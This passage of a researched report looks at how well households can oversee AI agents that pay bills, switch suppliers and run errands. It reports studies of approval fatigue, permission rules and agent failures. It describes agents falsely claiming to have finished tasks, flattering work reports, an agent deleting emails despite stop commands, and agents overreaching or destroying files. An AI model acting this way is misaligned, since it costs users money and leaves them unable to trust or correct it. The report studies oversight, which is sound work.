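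A second lender abandoned its trial after a week because it was worried by how much the new page had changed enrolment. Lenders earn interest on unpaid balances, which may partly explain its concern, but it could equally have feared more missed payments.

The trial weakens the claim that inattention keeps people in debt, but it doesn't refute Sakaguchi and colleagues. About three-quarters of the customers who saw the altered page still set up some automatic payment, so the trial mainly compared two kinds of automation and provides little evidence of what they would have paid by hand. It also covered only new cards and followed them for about half a year. Most likely, some people on automatic minimum payments have forgotten about the balance and could pay more, while many others know about it and can't pay more, so reminders wouldn't help them.

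### Letters that made switching easy

Automatic bill payment leaves a household with the same supplier. Britain's energy market provides evidence on automating the choice of supplier too. In 2019, about half of British energy customers were on default tariffs, which usually cost more than the deals people choose themselves.

Between 2018 and 2019 the energy regulator, Ofgem, tested partly automated switching in five randomised trials. The customers had been on a default tariff for at least three years (Ofgem, 2019). They got up to three letters with an estimate of how much they could save, an exclusive tariff available for a limited time, and the phone number and web address of an independent switching service. The service already had their tariff and energy use, so customers needed to give only a name and postcode to switch.

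In the three main trials, 27%, 24% and 30% of those who received the letters switched, compared with 3% to 5% of those who didn't. The last trial involved about 90,000 customers (Ofgem's *Record numbers of people save money*). In the first, about half of the switchers took the exclusive tariff and the rest chose other tariffs, with an average saving of £298 a year (BBC's *Energy switch trial brings savings*).

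Of the four jobs described at the start, the letters covered noticing and recommending, the switching service covered most of the execution, and customers still made the decision. With this help, people who had done nothing for three years switched at least five times as often as they otherwise would have, so many of them evidently hadn't been content with their tariff.

Even so, at least 70% of the customers didn't take a saving of that size. Some had probably not opened the letters or didn't believe them, and some who hadn't switched in the first trial did so when Ofgem wrote to them again six months later. A system that didn't wait for customers to agree would have reached the rest too. BEIS's *Energy retail* (2021) explains that the British government proposed testing such a system in July 2021. Under "opt-out switching", households that hadn't switched for a while would move to a competitive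 new contract unless they objected. Citizens Advice thought there was strong evidence for making switching easier for people who choose it, but called opt-out switching far more challenging.

### Services that switched people automatically

Private companies were already doing something similar for customers who signed up. The first British auto-switching service launched in 2016. A customer gave it her details and permission once, and it searched the market and moved her to a cheaper supplier, year after year. Auto-switching had around 300,000 users before the energy crisis, according to *Energy auto switching sites can leave customers paying more*. In 2020, only 2% of people who changed supplier had used an auto-switching service, according to Which?'s *Is energy autoswitching right for you* (2020).

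Customers had trouble judging how well the services searched. Citizens Advice's *Energy autoswitcher customers not always getting the best deals* found that some services compared fewer than 15 of about 70 suppliers while claiming to cover most of the market. As a result, some customers paid £70 a year more than if they had found a good deal themselves, though customers of other services got good deals. A household that had been on an expensive default tariff would still have seen its bill fall with one of the worse services, and would have had no reason to look for a better deal.

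Wholesale energy prices soared in the second half of 2021. Suppliers that had promised customers low prices couldn't cover their costs, and 28 of them failed that year (Choose, *Which energy firms have gone bust and why?*). By late October, 13 suppliers had failed within weeks, leaving about two million customers in need of a new one (Capstick, 2021, *Energy firm gone bust?*). Ofgem appointed other companies to supply these customers, so their energy wasn't cut off, but they lost their cheap deals.

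A service that picks suppliers on price tends to favour the cheapest, and some of these were charging too little to survive. Flipper, one of the best-known services, had 18,000 customers with failed suppliers when it closed. Utility Week's *Autoswitching service ceases trading* also mentions an industry expert who thought auto-switching customers made up a significant portion of those affected. That is possible, but even if all 300,000 earlier users had been with failed suppliers, they would have been about 15% of the two million customers affected.

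A personal finance journalist who let switching services choose his energy supplier describes accepting companies he would never have picked himself. In loveMONEY's *Energy bills* (2021), he says he used the services because he finds comparing tariffs mind-numbing. His first switch, to a company he had never heard of, saved him nearly £90. A year later he accepted another unknown company, Tonik, which went bust within months. He then moved to a different switching service, which found him a third, Green, and that failed too. He writes that he would have avoided Tonik and Green on a comparison site because he knew nothing about them, but that this "didn't feel like such an issue" when a switching service suggested them.

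His account shows that even someone who writes about household bills for a living can rubber-stamp switches. He could have refused each one, and he blames himself, not the service. A good first result can also make a person less careful, although the £90 was no guide to whether the next supplier would last. His caution about unfamiliar names was crude, but it covered a risk that a ranking by price left out.

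In response to the crisis, the UK government also paused its work on both opt-in and opt-out switching to help stabilise the market, so households never found out how they would fare if switching became the default.

### Permission that outlived the service's usefulness

From 2022 to early 2024, households could find hardly any savings worth switching for, according to BFY Group's *March saw 320k customer switches, with discounts available before April Price Cap* (2025). The auto-switching services that survived had few switches to make. Many customers presumably forgot about these services, which still had permission to switch them.

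When cheaper deals returned in 2024, some people learned that a switching service had changed their supplier only when they got an email about a direct debit due in ten days. Octopus Energy, a large supplier, looked into the complaints and sent a report to Ofgem. *Octopus Energy warns over 20,000 people hit with higher bills* (Laleye, 2024) relays its finding that most of the customers didn't know they were registered with a switching service. Some had signed up years earlier and heard nothing since. Others seemed to be tenants who had never given permission, because a previous occupier had registered the meter.

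The new deal cost £90 more than the same supplier charged direct customers, and it added exit fees. Octopus estimated that up to 20,000 customers could have been affected that year. Some of the auto-switching services charged fees, while others appeared to make their money by putting customers on more expensive tariffs (Energy Live News' *Thousands on costly energy tariffs with auto switching* (2024)).

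Octopus competes for these customers, so it has an interest in the figures it published, and a switching company called its criticism inaccurate and a threat to competition. Ofgem responded that it expected switching services to communicate clearly with customers before starting a switch. Even if 20,000 is much too high, the individual cases are a fair warning. Someone in 2018 sensibly gave authority to a service that was then saving people money. Six years later, the service could use that authority to make her worse off, although all she had done since was stop thinking about it.

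### Access that people forget they gave

Nobody has a full list of the households that once signed up with a switching service. Google, however, keeps a list of the outside apps that can access each user's account, for instance to read email or edit a calendar. A household agent that reads email would need the same kind of access. Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared what people remembered with the list in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*.

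Researchers first asked 432 people whether they had ever given an app this kind of access, and 52% recalled doing so. Later, 214 of them installed a browser extension that read the list of apps with access, and 67% had at least one. The gap suggests that some people had forgotten, but it doesn't measure forgetting exactly because only about half of the original group returned for the second survey. About 79% said they rarely or never reviewed the apps on the list.

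The researchers then showed people their own apps and asked which they wanted to keep. The odds that someone wanted to keep an app were about six times higher if they had used it recently, and about six times higher if they found it beneficial. People who wanted to change what an app could access were much more likely to want to remove it, perhaps because many apps offered only full access or none. After seeing the list, 95% said they would like a reminder to review it at least once a year.

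People seem to have sensible views about old permissions when shown them. It is less certain that they would act on a yearly reminder. About two-thirds of the participants were under 35, and they were answering researchers, who could be expected to approve of caution.

Their worries also didn't match the risks very well. They were more concerned about apps that could see their email address and other basic personal details than about apps that could read their emails or open their stored files. Some assumed that Google had vetted the apps. Users of a household agent could easily assume the same about a shop or service their agent connects to.

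Developers seldom remove unneeded permissions for users. In interviews for *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023), app developers gave several reasons for adding permissions but rarely had one for removing them, since doing so might break a working app. The paper also notes that Android phones had begun to check for unused permissions automatically. This helps when somebody has stopped opening an app, and a similar check would have helped with a switching service that had been silent for three years. It would not help with an agent that works every day under an instruction its owner has forgotten.

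### How far the comparison holds

The biggest difference between a direct debit and an agent is that the agent can read the bill. When the couple's broadband went up by $20 in March, a direct debit would have paid the higher amount. An agent could have compared the bill with the last one and told them about the increase. For electricity, Sexton suggested making customers click once a month to approve the payment, so that they would at least glance at the amount. An agent could instead tell them, for example, that they had used 12% more than last March, and suggest a reason. With a credit card, it could check the bank balance and pay more than the minimum in months with money to spare, which would help forgetful customers but not those who are short of cash.

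Sexton's and Sakaguchi's households were harmed because nobody read the bills, so an agent that reads them removes much of the harm. But a company can still adjust to what agents notice, just as the toll authorities adjusted to what drivers noticed. Suppose a popular agent alerts its users whenever a bill rises by more than 5%. A broadband company could raise its price by 4.9% every six months, and the couple's $80 bill would reach about $97 after two years without an alert. This is speculation, and an agent that also compared each bill with the one from a year earlier would catch the increase. Still, a company could discover a threshold shared by millions of households much more easily than it could work out how inattentive drivers are.

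The other difference is discretion, and here the older evidence is less reassuring. A direct debit pays one company whatever that company bills. It can pay too much or too little, but it can't choose a new supplier, accept an exit fee or decide that a cheap company is sound enough. Energy auto-switching services could make these decisions, which makes them the closest precedent for a household AI agent, although an agent can exercise discretion over far more than energy. The services searched too few suppliers, ignored the risk of bankruptcy or earned money from more expensive tariffs, and a monthly bill would not have revealed any of these failures.

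Consumer Decoded argues that people delegate readily when decisions are frequent, the stakes are low and errors are easy to detect and reverse. Bill payment mostly meets those conditions, at least for errors that lead to a late fee. The fee arrives within weeks, with a date and an amount on it, and the customers Gathergood and colleagues studied reacted to it. No similar event alerts people to extra credit card interest, and most people paying it continued to do so. The journalist learned that price had been a poor guide to energy suppliers only when the companies collapsed. Some of Octopus's customers didn't know they had a switching service until it acted again.

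## Do people keep checking what their agents do?

People can catch an agent's mistakes only by checking its work, which takes time and usually turns up nothing. Most people will therefore check less as the months pass, which is reasonable up to a point.

Suppose that Nora checks every errand her agent finishes. A check takes three minutes, which she values at $1, and catching a mistake saves her $30 on average. Checking is worth her while as long as the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 30. To estimate that chance from experience, she could use Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula in probability. After *n* errands without a mistake, it puts the chance that the next one goes wrong at

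1/(*n* + 2)

After 28 errands without a mistake, the chance of a mistake on the next one is 1 in 30, and checking it is worth no more than the effort it takes. The couple had seven items in March, so at that rate she would reach 28 errands in four months.

Stopping then isn't careless, but her estimate has two flaws. She counts every mistake she overlooked as a success, so she trusts an agent too quickly when its mistakes are hard to see. Her estimate also stops changing when she stops checking, so if an update makes the agent worse in October, she will still be relying on what she learned by July.

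By the same arithmetic, she should go on checking anything expensive. If a mistake in the car insurance would cost $600, a $1 check is worth making until the chance of a mistake falls to 1 in 600, and nobody renews car insurance often enough to establish that the chance is that low. Programmers describe adjusting their attention in roughly this way. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely they examined an agent's work depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was, what could go wrong and how rushed they were. Being rushed differs from the other factors because it leaves less time for checking without making a mistake any less likely.

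### Looking without seeing

People who check what their agents do can still miss problems. Psychologists first studied this in people such as pilots, who supervise machines that nearly always work. They call it automation complacency, meaning that people monitor an automated process less well than they would if they were doing the work by hand. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research and found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. The review found much the same for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's faulty advice or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias.

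Competing tasks are the normal condition of a household with an agent, since people hand over the paperwork in order to do something else.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people check an AI agent's work. In the study, 36 people who knew the programming language Python used a coding agent to complete six small tasks. Automatic checks ran on the agent's code, and the participants knew that these covered only the basics. In two tasks the code was correct, and in two others it contained a mistake that made the checks fail. In the remaining two, the code was wrong but passed the checks, so people could find the mistake only by reading the code or trying it out.

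Participants found and fixed the hidden mistake in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Knowing the subject helped. The six beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though both groups were small. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did. If the same holds at home, Nora's knowledge of car insurance will protect her more than her experience with agents.

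A visible failure made people more careful, but a single success afterwards may have been enough to undo the effect. When a hidden mistake came straight after a task with failed checks, participants caught it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller.

After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had turned out, participants fixed 51% of the hidden mistakes in the second half of the experiment, up from 28% in the first. Practice could explain some of the improvement, but the feedback may have helped too. Households rarely get such feedback, and nobody tells Nora that the policy she approved in March was the wrong one.

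### What programmers approve

The best records of how people supervise agents in real use come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In its original default mode, it asked the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which introduces an alternative to these permission prompts, reports that users accept 93% of them. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

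A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading the requests. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does.

Researchers can only tell careful approval from habit by including a request that people should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked in a practice environment and didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

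The testers had none of their own files at stake, so they were probably less careful than people would be at home. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click from the start. And the results support a change the company was making to its own product. Even so, fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because five out of six testers approved the dangerous command while still fresh.

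In the new default, called auto mode, a separate model, rather than the user, reviews each action. That model blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would switch to auto mode, so the change also affects people who have never programmed. If the test is a fair guide, these users will gain outcome control, because fewer bad actions will get through, but lose supervisory control, because they will see fewer of their agent's actions.

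The automatic reviewer can misjudge what a user has agreed to, which matters for household paperwork. An earlier version let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic also describes a user who asked an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on shared computers. The agent tried to delete the task with the closest matching name. The same mistake could easily happen to a couple with two gym memberships who ask an agent to cancel one.

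Many household mistakes don't look dangerous the way deleting a company's database does. A car policy with a $1,000 deductible looks wrong only to someone who knows how little the couple buying it have in savings, so the agent has to ask them.

Asking also has a drawback, as a test by the start-up Wajo shows. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) compared Wajo's assistant, Fo, with three AI models that had the same tools but only basic instructions. The errands involved invented businesses and people, and some could lead the assistant to email someone the user hadn't approved or share a private detail. Fo did nothing the user hadn't agreed to in 94% of these runs, compared with 59% to 75% for the three models.

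But Fo also consulted the user more. In matched errands where the right answer was always yes, the user replied to Fo 0.42 times per run, compared with 0.06 to 0.19 for the models. The user in this test was a program, which doesn't get bored. Some of Fo's score depends on that, because Fo often still tried to send the unwanted email, and a safeguard stopped it by holding the message and asking the user. A person who has answered yes to the last forty questions may well answer yes to that one too.

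### Do experienced users step in instead?

On a more hopeful reading, the programming data show that people learn to supervise differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds long.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something needs correcting.

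This is plausible, and it would be a sensible way to supervise. A person who reads every request has less attention left for the important ones. Anthropic makes this argument against rules that would require a human to approve every action.

The rise in interruptions is small, though. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports the same numbers under the heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing information or corrected the agent. In others, the agent was too slow or the user had already got enough help. If that mix is the same at every level of experience, experienced users interrupt to inform or correct the agent in about 3 turns out of 100, and new users in fewer than 2.

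Other explanations fit the figures too. Experienced users may give the agent harder work, which needs more correcting. People who disliked supervising an agent may have given up before their 750th session, so the experienced users may have differed from typical beginners from the start. The interruption figures also don't show what share of the agent's mistakes people caught. To learn that, Anthropic would have to plant mistakes in experienced users' sessions, as it did with the paid testers.

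The main difficulty for a household is that someone has to be present to interrupt the agent. A programmer often watches the agent work, but Nora's agent might spend twenty minutes on hold with an insurer while she is at the office, then agree to something before she reads about the call.

### The failures people don't see

How well stepping in works also depends on whether the worst failures are easy to see. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft and Georgia Tech researchers, covers 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, three centred on programming and five that discuss AI agents more broadly. A language model found 4,367 posts describing an agent that had handled a task in a way its user didn't want. The researchers sorted these failures into 23 types. The most common was an agent that kept running without making progress. Others included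 ignoring an instruction, departing from a plan the user had approved, and reporting work that the agent hadn't done.

Then 73 experienced users of agents read short scenarios illustrating the failures, and each rated five of the 23 types for seriousness and ease of noticing. People tended to think the more serious failures would be harder to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites. People rated getting around a security control as the most serious failure, at 4.24 out of 5, and expected it to be hard to spot. They rated asking permission unnecessarily, which is impossible to miss, at only 1.93 for seriousness.

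Participants gave opinions about written scenarios, and nobody measured whether they would have noticed the failures. People may also judge a failure more serious because it is hidden, which would produce the same correlation even if hidden failures did no more damage than visible ones. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type. Still, one would expect this pattern in a household, where people notice immediately if an agent asks too many questions but may not notice until much later that it raised the deductible.

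The study also found that people often don't recall their agents' failures without prompting. When Mittal and colleagues asked participants at the start to describe a time an agent had let them down, only 36 of the 73 gave a specific example. Their examples covered 14 of the 23 types, but after participants had read the scenarios, each type was familiar to at least one of them from experience. A survey that only asks households whether their agent has made mistakes will therefore miss many that people noticed but don't recall, as well as all those they never noticed.

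Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents that destroyed, damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could allow this. ("YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for letting an agent act without asking.) Failures in user review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of them, users had set the agent to run without approvals. In 31, the agent asked for approval, but the prompt didn't make clear what would happen. A few reports involved both.

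One of those unclear prompts showed a long line of code and offered the option "don't ask again". Another showed a short command that looked routine but ran a hidden script. Even a careful reader would have struggled to judge either. The household equivalent is a prompt that reads "Approve renewal with your current insurer?" but omits the price, deductible and notice period.

People seldom publicly report a disaster that somebody prevented, so the 105 reports don't show that review is useless. They also can't show how often people overlook harm, because people mostly report damage they have noticed. In the reports that made the timing clear, 83% of users noticed the damage at once, but many could do little about it by then. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved a loss that nobody could fully reverse.

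### When nobody checks a false report

Household mistakes are often reversible at first and become expensive only because they continue. The clearest example is an agent falsely reporting that it has cancelled something. As calculated earlier, a household with a one-in-ten chance each month of noticing an unwanted $15 charge expects to lose $135 without an agent. If the household believes a false report and its chance of noticing falls to one in fifty, it expects to make 49 payments, or $735.

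If every other cancellation works, and ignoring other costs such as the agent's fee, the agent leaves this household worse off once false reports exceed 135/735, or about 18% of cases. In general, if *a* is the monthly chance of noticing without an agent and *b* the chance after a false report, the limit is

[(1 − *a*)/*a*] ÷ [(1 − *b*)/*b*]

The loss comes from the drop in attention. If the household still noticed one time in ten, it would lose no more than it would without an agent, even if the agent never cancelled anything and always claimed it had.

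| Monthly chance of noticing without an agent | Expected loss without an agent | Limit if noticing falls to 2% | Limit if noticing falls to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $135 | 18% | 47% |
| 18% (average in the card data) | $68 | 9% | 24% |
| 50% | $15 | 2% | 5% |

Because attentive households have less to gain, it takes fewer false reports to make them worse off. They would probably also keep more of their attention, which helps them. The limits are too strict in one respect, because few subscriptions would run unnoticed for the four years that 49 payments take. If the subscription ended when the card expired after three years, the limit in the first row would rise from 18% to about 35%.

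In Liu's cancellation test, agents falsely claimed success in about 7% of all attempts on the obstructed website. The smallest model did so in 68% of its attempts. Two others exceeded the 9% limit for a household of average attentiveness, but neither exceeded 18%.

Other tests count false reports as a share of failures, not of all cases. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with eight model families. In the airline and shop tasks, the agent claimed success after 44% to 52% of its failures. At those rates, false reports would reach 18% of all cases only if the agent failed at 35% to 42% of its tasks. An agent that sticks to straightforward cancellations shouldn't fail that often, but one that takes on harder errands might. In Wajo's test, which included deliberate setbacks, its own assistant finished only 71% of the errands,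 and the open-source agent OpenClaw finished 42%.

The same study found that false claims made up only 3% of failures in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the result. Such checks evidently matter a great deal, and in a household they happen only if a person or another program opens the statement.

Nora can't assume that a simple errand needs no check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports more false claims of completion on easier tasks, because agents looked around briefly and declared themselves done. Smyth and colleagues suggest why false claims might instead be more common on difficult tasks, where people expect trouble. As work gets harder, finishing it takes the agent more effort, while claiming to have finished still takes little.

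In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), the AI model Gemini-3.1-Pro had a simple errand: returning an item to Amazon. It submitted the form, received a fake confirmation set up by the researchers, and declared the job finished without opening the order page. This was a stress test, and shops don't normally forge confirmations. But a real website can fail after confirming a request, and the couple could then miss the deadline of the 17th for returning their shoes.

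Mistaken reports also tend to overstate success. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69% of the agents' unfaithful claims made the task seem to have gone better than it had. An activity log written by a household's agent may therefore make the household's affairs look better than they are, even to someone who reads it every week.

### From programmers to households

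No study yet seems to have followed households with AI agents over months and recorded how much they check what the agents do. The closest research measures other things. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) used hypothetical scenarios to ask people which everyday tasks they would hand over, and calls for longer studies to see whether they keep to those limits after an agent has succeeded or failed. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) observed 20 people using OpenClaw in individual sessions. *Voice Agents* (2026), a research survey, mentions a project that tracked fifteen older adults' commands to a voice assistant at home for eighteen months to detect changes in their thinking and memory.

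Some evidence comes from everyday users, though it doesn't follow individuals over time. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 73,093 Reddit posts about people's own use of OpenClaw. People had mostly got what they cared about when they wrote about what the agent delivered, but mostly hadn't when they wrote about supervising it. In *I Hired an AI to Do My Chores*, Cheng (2026) describes setting up OpenClaw to deal with tasks such as a disputed medical bill, and ending up maintaining the agent instead. If supervising the agent is the part people like least, it is probably the first part they will stop doing.

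The programming evidence shows that skill doesn't guarantee proper supervision of an agent. Programmers understand the work and have good reason to protect their files, yet many approve requests by habit or turn the requests off. By August, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either bypassed approvals or told the agent not to ask again about a whole class of commands. People who find insurance tedious are unlikely to supervise an agent more carefully when it handles their insurance.

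However, it doesn't show what share of bad requests households would catch. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, and may face hundreds of prompts in a day. A family might get two or three a week, each about the family's own money. Its members should therefore be less tired of the prompts and care more about the answers, so they could easily catch more than 13.6% of bad requests.

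But a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic warns that the shift towards stepping in may be slower where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes matching oversight to how easily a task can be verified and reversed. By that standard, Nora doesn't need to watch closely when the agent cancels an app, since next month's statement will show whether it worked and she can ask again if it didn't. She should check the car insurance properly before the agent signs, because the policy will only be tested if she has an accident.

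Households' approvals may also be a poor guide to what they want. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a settled preference when it may only reflect fatigue. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which people had explicitly approved most of the overreach that wasn't stopped. An agent that learns from its owner's answers could treat thirty approvals given out of fatigue as permission to stop asking.

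Providers could measure how much households check by using the method of the tester experiment. With a family's consent, an agent could occasionally propose something slightly wrong but harmless, such as renewing a policy at last year's address, record whether anybody objected, and then cancel the proposal. Comparing the first month with the sixth would show how quickly checking declines. Telling people afterwards what they had missed might slow the decline, as it may have done for the programmers who saw their results halfway through.

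## Do standing instructions keep the user in charge?

People who won't check everything an agent does can still decide some things in advance. Nora could tell her agent never to spend more than $50 without asking, never to share her Social Security number, and to refuse every retention offer. She would make these decisions once, with no salesperson on the line, and they would apply later whether or not she was paying attention. For a single errand this can work very well. In Liu's cancellation test, agents told in advance to refuse offers never accepted one.

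An instruction that stays in force for a year is harder to get right, because it will cover situations that nobody foresaw when writing it.

### One rule through a year

In March the couple tell their agent to "cancel anything we haven't used for sixty days". In April the agent cancels the $13 language app, and in June a $15 film service. By the end of the following February they have avoided ten monthly payments for the app and eight for the film service, saving $250 if they would otherwise have kept paying.

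In July Nora's partner injures a knee and stops going to the gym. The agent cancels the membership in September, and rejoining costs $60. The couple wrote the rule for abandoned hobbies, but the gym's records don't distinguish an injury from a loss of interest.

In October Nora's mother goes into hospital, and the couple connect her accounts to the agent so that it can pay her bills. Nobody mentions the sixty-day rule. The agent applies it to her accounts as well, and in December it cancels the newspaper she has been too ill to read.

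In November Nora's working hours are cut. The couple would now happily cancel anything they hadn't used for thirty days, but the rule is still set at sixty, and they don't think to change it. In January the agent cancels their roadside assistance, which they have never used. The car breaks down in February and the tow costs $120.

After a year, the rule has left them about $70 better off, not counting the newspaper. They would have kept the whole $250 if they had exempted memberships with a joining fee and anything that works like insurance. Any of these mishaps could have prompted them to rewrite the rule, but they noticed only a problem with the gym, an upset parent and a towing bill, and didn't trace any of them to the instruction one of them had typed in March.

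This case is invented, but the pattern occurs in practice. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents by what had gone wrong between the agent and the people around it, in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. In 44 of them, authority that someone had given for one purpose came to cover others, or continued after the conditions that had justified it ended. For example, Microsoft's Copilot kept returning material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private. The counts cover only reported incidents, so they don't measure how common each kind of failure is.

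### Rules that an agent can ignore

Some rules fail sooner because nothing enforces them. Wang and colleagues describe a prohibition typed into a prompt as "a request the agent weighs against others". A safety researcher at Meta had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm with her before acting, but it began deleting her emails anyway and kept going despite her repeated commands to stop. It had deleted more than 200 by the time she reached her computer and shut the program down.

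A limit holds better when separate software checks each action before it goes through. But that software has to identify which actions the limit covers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had an AI model read the descriptions of 120 tools (operations an agent can perform, such as sending an email) and sort them by consequence. When Yan simulated a "never" rule, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have blocked, and blocked 4% that it shouldn't have. Referring doubtful cases to the user reduced misses to 11% but raised needless interruptions to 7%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so these rates are probably worse than a household would see.

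### What people do with "ask first"

Yan also tested whether people protect themselves better by writing rules or by deciding case by case. After exclusions, 113 American adults who didn't work in software each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, built around a trip.

Eleven of the actions were needed to do what the user had asked. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 of travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, announcing the trip publicly, reading recent bank transactions, and reading private messages.

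One group had to allow or refuse every action. In the second, an AI model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the user. The third group set their own rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five harmless actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell outside these categories and went ahead automatically.

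| | Approved every action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked about 20 percentage points less than the group that had to approve each action, a difference too large to put down to chance. They blocked about 14 points less than the model-review group, but that difference is less certain. All three groups let most of the necessary actions through.

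The rules had so little effect because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask me first", 16 were "never" and 10 were "do it automatically". The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreach actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their automatic rules let 15 through. The other 199 produced prompts, and people approved 133 of them.

That approval rate is hard to compare with the other groups' because people who had chosen "never" for private information weren't asked about it, so those who were asked may have been more relaxed about privacy. But this can't explain the whole difference. Among all 35 people who wrote rules, including those who weren't asked, the agent read private messages for 19 (54%), compared with 35% of the group that approved every action and 43% of the model-review group.

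The experiment can't show why people who had written rules approved more. They may have assumed that anything that reached them had already passed a check.

It is also debatable how much of this was a loss of control. All 31 rule-writers who were asked about the call to the airport agreed to it, and the call doesn't seem to have harmed anyone. Some may have been pleased to have travel insurance. However, before the session Yan had asked everyone how they would want an agent to handle similar situations. In 56 cases, a person in the own-rules group had answered "never" and later got a prompt about the matching action. They approved it in 24 of those cases. Some may have had good reasons to reconsider once they saw the details, but "ask me first" did not protect any who approved prompts without considering them.

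For private information, "never" would have blocked all the overreach without getting in the way of anything the user had asked for. Only 10 of the 35 chose it. The others couldn't have known in advance that the tasks wouldn't require private information, and someone in that position will naturally see "never" as rash and "ask me first" as careful.

People in all three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between the groups. A company that only surveyed its customers would miss that one design let through one and a half times as much overreach as another.

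The study has limits. Sessions took about 11 minutes, and nobody's own money or messages were at stake. The four categories were broad, so people might have made firmer choices if they could have written narrower rules. The designs differed in several ways, so the study can't show which difference mattered. Yan worked alone, though with a plan registered beforehand, and added later recruits to the own-rules group without random assignment. Among the 94 people from the original random assignment, the gaps were larger (25 and 19 points), but only 16 of them had written rules.

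### Can people find and withdraw what they granted?

A household must be able to find an old rule to correct it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 research systems that adapt an agent's permissions to each user. Only six clearly let the user change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Another two changed their rules based on the user's yes-or-no answers and offered no way to reverse the change, so a tired person who clicked "yes" would be setting a rule without knowing it.

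Commercial agents did better on this point. Michael and Roesner tried five of them in May and June 2026, and most let users edit permissions afterwards. But each had gaps:

- Anthropic's Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", under which it sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating a draft email.
- Claude Cowork, which works with files on the user's computer, had no way within the app to take back access to a folder. Old sessions kept their access if the user reopened them.
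- ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance.
- ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings that they could find for that browser. It opened Gmail there freely, although the same step needed permission in chat mode.
- OpenAI's Codex had a clearly marked switch for automatic review, but it applied to every tool at once.

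These products change quickly, and all of them predate Muse. A family can repeat the test in ten minutes by trying to list everything its agent may do, narrow one permission, and revoke another.

Revoking a permission in the agent's app may not be enough, because a bank or shop that relied on it also has to find out. A draft internet standard, *AAP* (2026), would make permissions short-lived and pass revocations on to participating organisations within a fixed time.

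### Payment mandates

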